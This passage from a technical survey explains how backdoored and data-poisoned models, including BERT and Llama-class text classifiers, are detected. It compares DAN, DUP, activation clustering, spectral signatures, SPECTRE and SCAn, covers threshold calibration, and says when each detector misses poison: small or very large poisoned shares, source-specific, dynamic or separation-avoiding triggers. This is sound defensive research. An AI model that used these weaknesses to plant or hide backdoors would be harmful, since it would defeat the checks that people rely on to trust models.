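*DUP* (AAAI 2026) compared its own detector with DAN on four models: BERT, the similarly sized BART, and versions of Llama and Qwen with about 3 billion parameters. It tested each model with four backdoors, one at a time, triggered by a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical pattern and a Biblical writing style. DAN's average AUROC on SST-2 was only 73.89%.

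The larger models account for little of the drop, since the average on BERT alone was 76%. On BERT, DAN missed 41% of inputs with a rare-word trigger, compared with none in the original test, and 96% of inputs with a sentence trigger, compared with 0.27%. An earlier retest in *BadActs* (2024), which DAN's first author co-wrote, was also disappointing, with AUROCs between 65% and 79% for DAN on BERT and SST-2.

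Both retests poisoned 20% of the training data and trained for five passes through it, whereas for the word and sentence triggers Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% and trained for three passes. The trigger sentence in DUP was "I watch this 3D movie", while the original was about watching a film with friends three weeks earlier. DUP also counts every triggered input, whereas Chen and colleagues count only those that the model assigns to the target class. Counting every input is unfair to DAN when a backdoor often fails to activate, as with the Biblical style, which worked on BERT only 82% of the time. But this difference cannot explain the results for the word and sentence triggers, which always worked.

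The software may also have affected the results. DUP used public implementations of the rival methods, and the example command on Chen and colleagues' code page averages the layers' z-scores instead of taking the maximum. Even so, averaging missed only 4.89% of sentence-triggered reviews in the original tests.

Layer selection is probably not the main reason *DUP*'s detector outperforms DAN, although the paper attributes the advantage to choosing informative layers instead of using them all. In the paper's own results, the detector's AUROC on BERT with the sentence trigger was still 99.80% when it used all the layers, compared with 57.96% for DAN.

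Another difference, which may matter more, is that DUP shrinks its covariance matrix. DAN fits its own to about 700 SST-2 reviews, fewer than the 768 numbers in a BERT representation, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse and the result depends on how the software handles that. A generalised inverse ignores shifts in directions where the clean reviews did not vary, while adding a small constant to the diagonal makes those shifts count heavily. *BadActs* also attributes DAN's poor results to high dimensionality. In DUP's retest, DAN did better on datasets with more validation texts, with an average AUROC of 86.06% on Yelp reviews (about 3,000 texts) and 92.20% on AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics (about 12,000 texts). But neither retest establishes the cause. The datasets differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues got their excellent results with just as few SST-2 reviews.

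On AG's News, DAN's false alarm rate averaged 40.55%, against a target of 5%. The rate was between 4.5% and 5.3% in ten of the 16 combinations of model and attack, but it was 100% in the other six, meaning DAN flagged every clean article. AUROC in those six was still between 87% and 99.9%. It was above 99.8% in four of them, so a better threshold would have worked well in at least those four.

DUP gives no reason for the six failures. A threshold that 95% of clean validation articles pass should not flag every clean test article from the same source, so a fault in the calibration or the code seems more likely than a weakness in the distances. The failures also lower DAN's average miss rate, because a detector that flags every article has a miss rate of zero. The average was 23% across all combinations, but 37% across the ten where the threshold worked.

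### How DUP chooses layers and combines scores

DUP's detector divides its clean data into a calibration part and a validation part. It computes each layer's Calinski–Harabasz score on the calibration part and keeps the three layers with the highest scores. This score is the variation between class centroids divided by the variation within classes, adjusted for the number of classes and inputs. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) had used a similar rule in *PKAD* to look for poisoned training data with a pretrained language model. They found that layer 26 of Gemma-7b separated the topics in AG's News slightly better than the final layer, scoring 14.25 against 13.93.

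At the three chosen layers, DUP computes the Mahalanobis distance to a single centroid for all classes and averages the results. It then adds a measure of how the representation changes between layers. Subtracting each layer's vector from the next gives 11 steps in a 12-layer network. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of these steps and the strength of each, called its singular value. DUP divides the largest singular value by the sum of all singular values. The ratio is 1 if all the steps lie along the same line, and 1/11 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. The reasoning is that a trigger tends to push the representation in one dominant direction, which raises the ratio.

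DUP converts both measures to z-scores and combines them:

score = 0.9 × (z-score of the distance) + 0.1 × (z-score of the ratio).

It sets the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on the validation data. On SST-2, the average AUROC over the 16 combinations was 96.85%, the miss rate was 10.04% and the false alarm rate was 6.74%. Averaged over all three datasets, these figures were 98.13%, 6.34% and 5.90%.

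Layer selection made the biggest difference on BART with the rare-word trigger, where AUROC was 74.73% with all layers and 99.27% with the best three. On Llama with the grammatical trigger, however, using the last half of the layers worked better than selecting three, with an AUROC of 98.94% compared with 92.94%. The between-layer ratio contributed much less overall. It raised AUROC from 85.71% to 99.27% in the same BART test, but in the other 11 tests of the ratio it changed AUROC by little more than one point at most, and in two of them it made detection slightly worse.

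These results are probably somewhat optimistic. DUP's three layers and weight of 0.9 were chosen by comparing several values on SST-2 attacks, but a real defender has no triggered inputs to make this comparison. The selection rule also uses only clean data, so it finds the layers that best separate the classes, which may not be the layers where a trigger is visible. For example, EP was clearest in BERT's early layers and much weaker in the last, but the DUP evaluation did not include this attack.

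### A threshold for the largest of twelve scores

Because DAN keeps the largest of 12 z-scores, a clean text has 12 chances to look abnormal. Suppose the layers were independent and the defender set a separate threshold at each one that flags 5% of clean texts. The share of clean texts flagged by at least one layer would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

To bring this down to 5%, each layer could flag only 0.43% of clean texts. Real layers are far from independent, because each transforms the previous layer's output, so 0.43% would be stricter than necessary. The correct figure depends on how closely the layers' scores agree, which the defender doesn't know.

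The defender can more easily calibrate the maximum itself, by computing the complete DAN score for every held-out clean text and choosing the threshold that 5% of the scores exceed. Those scores already reflect any agreement between layers. If the 12 z-scores were independent and normally distributed, the threshold would be 2.63, compared with 1.64 for a single layer. Chen and colleagues set the threshold on the final score this way, as does DUP.

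*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses the highest error over several stages of image generation. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of this maximum on harmless prompts, then sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. This needs less data than estimating a high percentile directly, but it relies on the maximum following a normal distribution, and maxima usually have a longer upper tail. For the largest of 12 independent normal scores, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives false alarms on about 0.5% of clean inputs, compared with 0.13% if the maximum were normally distributed.

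With very little clean data, the defender can set the threshold at the highest held-out clean score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this when comparing whole models, where each model is one data point. If a new clean model comes from the same source as n held-out ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so its chance of scoring highest is 1/(n + 1). A false alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 held-out clean models.

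### How precise the false alarm rate is

A threshold set from 100 clean inputs to flag 5% of them rests on just five inputs. Another 100 would give a somewhat different threshold. The standard deviation of the resulting false alarm rate is about

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 2.2 percentage points.

If a threshold is set on 100 clean inputs to give a false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate will lie between about 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten. The standard deviation of the actual rate shrinks slowly, to about 1 percentage point with 500 clean inputs and 0.5 with 2,000. For a target of 1%, 100 clean inputs leave a standard deviation of about 1 point, as large as the target. If DAN's threshold on SST-2 was set on the 174 held-out reviews, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the average false alarm rate of 6.00% that Chen and colleagues measured on test data is unsurprising for a 5%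 target.

Kou and colleagues use split-conformal calibration, which relies on the same ranking argument as above. It guarantees that the false alarm rate is at most the chosen target, on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 held-out clean scores, the threshold for a 5% target is the fifth highest, and a new clean input has a chance of at most 5/101 of exceeding it. A 1% target requires at least 99 held-out inputs. The scores need not be normally distributed, but new clean inputs must come from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantee applies to the average over all clean inputs, so the rate may be much higher for one unusual group of them.

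*InstantForget* (2026), a defence that also uses Mahalanobis distance, gives a guarantee for a particular calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where q is the target and n is the number of held-out clean inputs. This bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution and every threshold at once. With a 5% target, 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, it allows a rate of up to 18.6%. Getting the bound down to 6% would take more than 18,000 clean inputs. As *InstantForget* points out, the guarantee covers only clean inputs and promises nothing about detecting triggered ones.

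### Comparing an input with itself

All these thresholds depend on how much clean inputs differ from one another, and that variation can easily hide a small shift. A defender who has a candidate trigger, such as an odd phrase that recurs in flagged texts, can make a more sensitive comparison by adding it to clean texts and measuring how far each text's representation moves. Each text is compared with its own original, so the differences between texts largely cancel out.

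But any edit to an input moves its representation, so this measurement needs its own baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure does not by itself show gender bias.

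Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless edit of the same input that changes a similar share of the words. For every input, the researcher subtracts the effect of the harmless edit from the effect of the targeted one, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. They measured changes in the model's answers, but the method works equally well for distances between representations.

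In this invented example, a defender suspects that a phrase is a trigger and has eight clean film reviews. The defender makes two copies of each review, inserting the suspected phrase in one and an innocent phrase of the same length at the same place in the other. The table gives the Euclidean distance from each copy to the original.

| Review | Suspected phrase | Innocent phrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
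| 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Suppose that two clean reviews are typically 10 apart, and that clean reviews lie 7 from their centroid on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A movement of 2.3 is less than a quarter of the usual distance between two clean reviews. If the movement is at right angles to the line from the centroid, as most movements in high dimensions nearly are, a typical review ends up √(7² + 2.3²) = 7.4 from the centroid instead of 7. Its z-score rises by only 0.4, so a detector that uses distance from the centroid would almost certainly miss it.

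A permutation test can show whether the mean difference of 0.7 is likely to be chance. If the two phrases had the same effect, it would not matter which copy of a review had which label. Swapping the labels on a review reverses the sign of its difference. With eight reviews, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to swap or keep the labels. Only the original labels and the arrangement that swaps just review 4 give a mean of 0.7 or more. The p-value is 2/256 = 0.8%, which is fairly strong evidence that the suspected phrase moves these reviews farther than the innocent one does.

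The permutation test assumes only that the labels are interchangeable when there is no effect, a condition called exchangeability. The data need not be normally distributed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses an unpaired version to compare a model's answers to an original prompt with its answers to an edited one. This version pools the two groups of answers and shuffles them. Using it on the distances in the example would discard the information about which two copies came from the same review.

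Still, a low p-value does not prove that the phrase is a trigger. Even in a network with no backdoor, "utterly dreadful" would probably move a film review's embedding farther than "on Tuesday evening". A fairer test compares the suspected phrase with many innocent ones, including some that are rare or emotional. The defender inserts each phrase into all the reviews and ranks the phrases by average movement. If the suspected phrase ranks first against 99 innocent ones, the p-value is 1/100.

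Such a ranking can also take direction into account. A trigger should move many reviews in roughly the same direction, towards the target class. The average of eight movements of length 2.3 that all point the same way has a length of 2.3, while the average of eight movements of length 1.6 in unrelated directions has a length of only about 1.6/√8 = 0.6. An innocent phrase can also have a consistent effect, so the defender should calculate this average for every phrase and rank the phrases by its length.

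Testing many candidate phrases raises the same problem as testing the 12 layers. A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 harmless phrases. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives a safe level of 0.005% for each phrase, but with eight reviews the p-value can't fall below 1/256, or about 0.4%. The defender would need at least 15 reviews, even if the phrase had the larger effect in every one.

Kou and colleagues use a related comparison when they have no candidate trigger. For each screenshot, they measure how far the representation moves when they change the instruction and how far it moves when they blur parts of the screen. Both movements tend to be larger for unusual clean screens, which lie farther from the centroid. Doubling the distance, for example, goes with a 33% to 41% larger movement when the instruction changes. They therefore compare each movement with the typical value for clean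 screens at the same distance.

In one of their attacks, a small icon appears at a random place on the screen and makes the agent click on it. The representation stays close to those of clean screens, so Mahalanobis distance alone fails to detect the trigger. But the representation moves much less than normal when the instruction changes, because the icon determines where the agent clicks.

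## Finding a hidden second group within a class

The thresholds described so far depend on clean reference data. If a defender has only an untrusted training set, poisoned examples may distort both the centroid and the covariance matrix. But in most attacks the poisoned examples share a label, as the stop signs with yellow squares did, so the defender can train a network on all the data and check whether the representations in each class form one group or two.

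### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering looks directly for a second group within each class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take each class's representations from the last hidden layer, reduce them to 10 dimensions and run 2-means, which places two centroids to minimize the total squared distance from each point to the nearer centroid. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two clusters matched the poisoned and clean images 99.97% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels.

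2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One clue is the relative size of the clusters. A poisoned class splits into a small cluster of poisoned images and a large one of clean images, while a clean class usually splits close to 50/50. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. A third, slower test is to remove a suspicious cluster, train a new network without it, and use that network to classify the removed images. If those images are stop signs with a yellow square added as the trigger, the new network will classify them as stop signs because it was not trained on the trigger.

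The most reliable test is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how it labels the removed images, though this is slow. Cluster sizes can miss the poison. In a class of warning signs with 30% poison, the clusters held 29% and 71% of the images, almost the same as the 30/70 split in a clean class of handwritten 4s. The silhouette score was 0.09 for the warning signs with and without poison, so it didn't help either. The retrained network gave 99% of the removed poisoned images their original label.

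These experiments all used fairly large poisoned groups, about 10% of the class or more. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested smaller ones on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean training images per class, using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. They even specified which of the clustering method's two clusters held more poison, then randomly removed 1.5 times as many images from that cluster as there were poisoned images. This caught 375 poisoned images when there were 500, but only 54 when there were 250 and 11 when there were 125.

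Small poisoned groups are hard to find with 2-means because it can often lower the total squared distance more by cutting the clean images in half. If clean images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in their widest direction, cutting them down the middle lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64σ². Separating a poisoned group that makes up a share ε of the class and lies at distance D lowers it by ε(1 − ε)D². The second reduction is larger only if D is above 3.7σ at ε = 5%, or above 8σ at ε = 1%.

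### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues score each example instead of dividing the class into clusters. For every class, their method subtracts the centroid μ from each representation and finds the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has those vectors as its rows, and it is also the first direction that PCA would find. The score of an example x is its squared projection onto v:

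score(x) = ((R(x) − μ)·v)².

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method works because a second group adds variance along the line between the two centroids. Let Δ be the vector from one centroid to the other. The covariance matrix of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If this term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance turns towards Δ. Clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, so the combined centroid stays near the clean images. The poisoned images therefore lie much farther from the centroid along v and get higher scores.

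Tran and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees this. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With 5% poison, the centroids must be √(6/0.05) = √120, or about 11, standard deviations apart, and with 1% poison, √600, or about 24.5. At that separation, there is a threshold that fewer than ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than ε of the poisoned ones fall below. This guarantee still allows many false alarms. With 5% poison, nearly 250 of 5,000 clean images could score above the threshold, about as many as there are poisoned images.

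The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice the method works with smaller gaps. The proof covers every possible distribution, including ones much harder to separate than real representations. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored planes to the bird class, the top singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1194 to 1613. The second and third values were then 1207 and 1130, very close to the first and second values for clean birds, 1194 and 1116. The poison had evidently created a new direction of greatest variance, and the old directions each moved down one place.

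The same measurements give a rough estimate of the gap between the clean and poisoned centroids. The poison moved the class centroid by 6.2. If the class had 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, which fits the other numbers, the poisoned images were 1/11 of the total, so their centroid was 11 × 6.2 = 68 from the clean one. Clean birds had a standard deviation (σ) of 1194/√5000 = 17 in their widest direction, so the gap was about 4σ, half of the 8.1σ that the guarantee requires at this share of poison.

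In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which covered eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each, the method removed every poisoned image in four cases and left 57 in the worst case. Even then, it removed enough to disable the backdoor. After retraining, the network gave the target label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The difference was no larger in any of the other seven attacks.

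### The cost of always removing something

The defender does not know how many examples are poisoned, or in which class, and has to assume an upper limit. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times this limit from every class. With a limit of 250, that is 375 images from each of ten classes:

10 × 1.5 × 250 = 3,750.

At most 250 of the 3,750 images the method discards are poisoned, so it discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean training set. The method ranks examples within a class but does not test whether the class contains any poison, so it discards 3,750 images even if nobody has poisoned the data.

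This waste did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%. It could matter more in a data set with rare but important cases, because the discarded images are the ones that differ most from the rest of their class along v.

Removal can also backfire. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests with 125 poisoned images, the method removed only clean ones, which slightly raised the share of poison in the class. The backdoor worked on 63% of triggered images before the removal and on 83% after it. (Some of this increase may be chance, because separate training runs give different results.)

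### SPECTRE: recovering the clean spread

The failure with 125 images has a simple geometric cause. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 1 in their widest direction and 0.3 along the gap, and that the 5% of poisoned examples lie 4 units away with the same spread. The variance along the gap is

0.3² + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.85,

which is still less than 1. The top singular vector therefore points in the widest direction, where the two groups overlap completely, even though they are 4/0.3 = 13 standard deviations apart along the gap. Hayase and colleagues found that real triggers commonly hide in such narrow directions.

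A defender who knew the clean covariance matrix could whiten the data, that is, rescale them so that clean representations have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance along the gap would then be 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 13.3² = 9.4, far above the rest. But the defender has only the mixed data, and whitening these with their own covariance matrix divides the variance along the gap by 0.85, so it becomes 1 like all the others and the signature disappears. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a formal version of this argument, in which the top direction after ordinary whitening is random, so in high dimensions it is likely to be almost at right angles to the gap.

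SPECTRE needs an estimate of the clean data's covariance that a small amount of poison cannot distort much. Its robust estimator starts with the ordinary covariance matrix and looks for a quadratic combination of features that varies more than it would in normally distributed data with that covariance. If it finds one, it discards the examples with the most extreme values of that combination and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when the remaining data look close enough to normally distributed.

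The number of examples this requires grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE first uses PCA to reduce the representations to k dimensions. How much poison it catches depends heavily on k. Across the attacks Hayase and colleagues tested, keeping 20 dimensions caught none of the poison in the worst case, and keeping 100 caught 4%. SPECTRE tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the examples the highest average outlier score, which raised the worst case to 87%.

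The outlier score also differs from that of spectral signatures. If h is a whitened representation and S is the covariance matrix of all the whitened data, the score is

hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As α grows, directions with more variance get more weight, until only the top one matters. SPECTRE uses α = 4, a compromise that helps when an attacker spreads the poison over several triggers, and so over several directions.

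The table shows how many poisoned images each method caught when the trigger was a single pixel. Every method removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, all from the target class.

| Poisoned images | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE with ordinary covariance | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 54 | 103 | 203 | 249 |
| 125 | 11 | 0 | 51 | 122 |

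After retraining, the backdoor worked on 88% of triggered images in the 250-image case with spectral signatures and on 0.1% with SPECTRE.

SPECTRE also loses fewer clean images because it looks for the target class first. It computes the average outlier score for each class and picks the class with the highest average. This identified the right class in every attack that worked on more than a third of triggered images. With 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE then removes 375 images instead of 3,750, and only 126 of the 375 are clean. But some class always has the highest score, so a defender can't use this rule alone to determine that a data set is clean.

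Hayase and colleagues ran most of their tests with trucks labelled as deer. SPECTRE sometimes did much worse on other pairs of classes. When they used three different pixels as triggers and 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE caught only one of the poisoned images, and the backdoor worked on 67% of triggered images after retraining. The researchers suspect that for some pairs the network merges poisoned and clean representations before the layer that SPECTRE examines.

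### SCAn: borrowing the spread from other classes

Tang and colleagues avoid estimating the clean spread from the suspicious class. Their method, SCAn, treats every representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μ_t + e.

SCAn splits each image's representation into two parts. The first, μ_t, is the identity of class t, which is the same for every image in the class. The second, e, is the variation between images, such as lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same normal distribution in every class. It estimates the covariance matrix S of the variation from a small clean set that includes many classes. The algorithm alternates between splitting each representation into its two parts and updating the estimates of how much each part varies.

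SCAn then fits two models to each class in the training set, one with a single centre and one with two centres and the same covariance S around each. To find the two centres, SCAn assigns images to two subgroups at random, computes a centre for each subgroup, and reassigns every image to the centre that is nearer by Mahalanobis distance. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

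A likelihood-ratio test compares the two models by asking how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. Since both models use the same S, the result depends only on distances:

J = sum over all images of [d²(r, μ_t) − d²(r, μ_j)],

where d is Mahalanobis distance and μ_j is the centre of the image's subgroup.

J measures how much better two centres fit than one, and two centres fit better even in a clean class. If the variation is normal, cutting a clean class in half gains about 0.64 per image, for the same reason as in 2-means. A class in which 5% of images lie 10 standard deviations from the rest gains 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 per image. SCAn finds the baseline by comparing classes with one another:

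J* = |J − median of J over all classes| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when values are normally distributed. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if J* exceeds e², or about 7.4. The comparison depends on most classes being clean.

Unlike the removal rule in spectral signatures, this test can report that a class contains no second group. It also doesn't require the poisoned group to be far from the clean one along the direction of greatest variance, because S rescales every direction first. Tang and colleagues designed the test for source-specific attacks, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. The network must therefore use the image's content as well as the trigger, and the representations of triggered images mix with clean ones from the target class when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance.

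SCAn was tested on 1,376 backdoored networks for GTSRB and 320 for CIFAR-10, once with ordinary backdoors and once with source-specific ones. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold was low enough to find 99% of target classes.

| Method | Ordinary, GTSRB | Source-specific, GTSRB | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Source-specific, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
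| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 14.1% | 100% | 8.4% | 99.2% |

Activation clustering detected ordinary backdoors perfectly but was nearly useless against source-specific ones, at least when Tang and colleagues judged its clusters by silhouette score. They did not report results for spectral signatures, which they considered a special case of clustering. Both methods are weak against source-specific backdoors, but the single-pixel results show that they can perform quite differently.

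SCAn needs a small amount of clean data. In these comparisons it had 1,000 clean images. In another test on source-specific backdoors, 0.3% of the data set was enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. It needs more clean data if an attacker plants several backdoors with different target classes, because this raises J in many classes and makes the target classes stand out less. With 1% of the data as a clean set, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight triggers. Finding 21 target classes among the 43 in GTSRB required 18% of the data.

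SCAn also needs enough poisoned examples to form a group. Tang and colleagues adapted it to check inputs one at a time, and estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise the next one. A defender whose system receives only one triggered input would therefore get no warning.

The assumption that all classes vary alike is plausible for faces and traffic signs, since anyone can smile and any sign can be in shadow. It is less obviously true of general photographs, where a class such as "dog" may vary far more than others. Such a class gets a higher J even when none of its images are poisoned, as happened to some extent with face classes that mixed photographs of babies and adults. J also tends to be larger in larger classes because it is a sum over images.

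Dynamic triggers can also cause misses, because they may not produce a compact second group. This probably explains why SCAn did poorly in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

### When the second group is as large as the first

Most of these methods were easier to defeat with less poison, but Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found that too much poison can also defeat them. The experiments used a small white square as the trigger and measured poison as a share of the whole training set, so 1% poison in CIFAR-10 puts 500 poisoned images in the target class.

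| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Backdoor success | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Clustering, share of poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 81.1% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the target class contains 5,000 genuine images and 5,000 poisoned ones. Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes. The poisoned share of the class is just below this limit in the 5% attack but well above it in the 10% attack, so clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs at 10%.

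Spectral signatures fail for a different reason. If the two groups are a distance D apart and the poisoned share is ε, clean images lie εD from the combined centroid on average and poisoned ones (1 − ε)D. These distances are 0.09D and 0.91D at 9% poison, and 0.33D and 0.67D at 33%. At 50% they are equal, so the squared projection no longer shows which group an image belongs to, even though the direction v may be correct. Tran and colleagues' guarantee applies only when ε is below one half.

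Tamang tried to improve detection by averaging the two methods' scores. This helped at the lower rates, and at 5% the combined score reached an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 81.1% for spectral signatures. At 10%, however, it was no better than spectral signatures alone. The likelihood-ratio test should be less sensitive to the balance between groups, because ε(1 − ε)D² is largest when the groups are the same size. In source-specific tests on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues added 800 poisoned images to target classes averaging about 900 genuine images, and SCAn still found nearly all the poisoned ones.

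Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. On CIFAR-10, clustering flagged nothing in three of five runs, but flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images (roughly 1,500 and 1,700) in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and Tamang has no explanation yet for the different results. On a set of chest X-rays, clustering produced no false alarms.

Developers still use the two methods together. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each participant runs both spectral signatures and activation clustering on its own examples to find suspicious ones, because one method may catch what the other misses. That sometimes happens, but Tamang saw both methods fail at once when a large share of the data was poisoned, and a malicious participant can poison a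 large share of its own data.

Results from one kind of network may not apply to another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ten attacks separated poisoned from clean representations. Simple patches and blended patterns produced clearly separate groups. Attacks designed to avoid separation produced much less of it, but they were unreliable. One worked on 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when 0.3% of the data was poisoned, but on only 30% when 5% was poisoned.

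Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight of the attacks by separation and found similar orders on two convolutional networks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between one of these networks and a vision transformer was only 0.35, partly because some attacks barely worked on the transformer. Still, nearly all the image results in this section come from convolutional networks.

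The method has done even worse on models that write code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied spectral signatures to training data whose poisoned examples had no explicit trigger, so training had no single feature to amplify. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 out of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of poisoned examples caught. The detector also flagged 10% of the examples in data with no poison.

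## False alarms from natural variation within classes

Clean data can show the same signs as poisoned data, such as a second cluster or a large distance from the centroid. Different detectors often misjudge the same clean models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams' detectors had misjudged. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of all clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs). In one round, half of them had been trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven available data sets. But neither pattern held in every round, and the report does not establish a cause.

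### A clean subgroup that looks poisoned

The simplest cause is a class with more than one natural group. Take an invented class of 1,000 clean speed-limit signs, 950 photographed by day and 50 at night. Along one direction in embedding space, the daytime signs have a mean of 0, the night signs have a mean of 6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the whole class is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and its variance is

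1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71,

which gives a standard deviation of 1.65. A typical night sign therefore has a z-score of (6 − 0.3) / 1.65 = 3.5. A detector that flags everything above 3 flags 78% of the night signs and almost none of the others.

Calibrating the threshold on clean data doesn't keep false alarms from concentrating in one part of a class. A threshold that flags exactly 5% of the clean images in the class flags about 99% of the signs photographed at night and fewer than 0.1% of those photographed in daylight. The system meets the defender's target for the overall false alarm rate but is unusable at night.

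A clustering test has the same problem. Fitting two centres to this class instead of one reduces the squared error by about 1.71 squared standard deviations per image, compared with 0.64 for a clean class with a single group. Every number in the example would be the same if the 50 images were instead stop signs with yellow squares whose embeddings had the same distance and spread.

Local distances can help avoid these false alarms. The nearest neighbours of a new night sign are other night signs, which are about as far from one another as the new image is from them, so its local outlier factor is close to 1. This works only if the reference set contains enough night signs. A set of 30 images would contain one or two on average, and about one in five such sets would contain none.

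### Rare inputs

A sufficiently rare legitimate input has no close neighbours, so local distances make it look more anomalous. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested a poisoning defence called EPIC on data with under-represented groups. EPIC removed nearly all the poisoned examples in some settings, but it also removed legitimate examples from those groups because they were strong outliers. Models trained on the remaining data did worse on those groups, a drop that average accuracy can conceal.

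*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) found a similar pattern with a privacy filter. The data were handwritten digits, with most of each class in one colour and a minority in another. The filter removed minority images more often, and the imbalance shrank as the minority grew. An audit without the filter, which measured how much information the trained model leaked about whether a particular example had been in the training data, suggests why. The leakage was 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one, so the network memorised the rare example far more. Any method that selects examples with an unusually strong individual effect will tend to select rare ones.

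More reference data from the rare group would help, but collecting it may be impractical. For training data, the defender can use the retraining test from activation clustering, in which night-time speed-limit signs should keep their label. This test can also fail, because a network retrained without night-time signs may misclassify them.

### Unequal spread and heavy tails

Many detectors use one covariance matrix for all classes, and SCAn also treats every class as varying in the same way. For example, two equally common classes might be normally distributed along a single direction, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their pooled standard deviation is √((1 + 9) / 2) = 2.24. A threshold of 4.93 on the distance from the class centroid flags 5% of clean inputs overall, including 10% of those in the more varied class but fewer than one in a million in the less varied class. If a trigger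 moves an input 4 standard deviations from the centroid of the less varied class, the detector misses it because the distance is still below the threshold.

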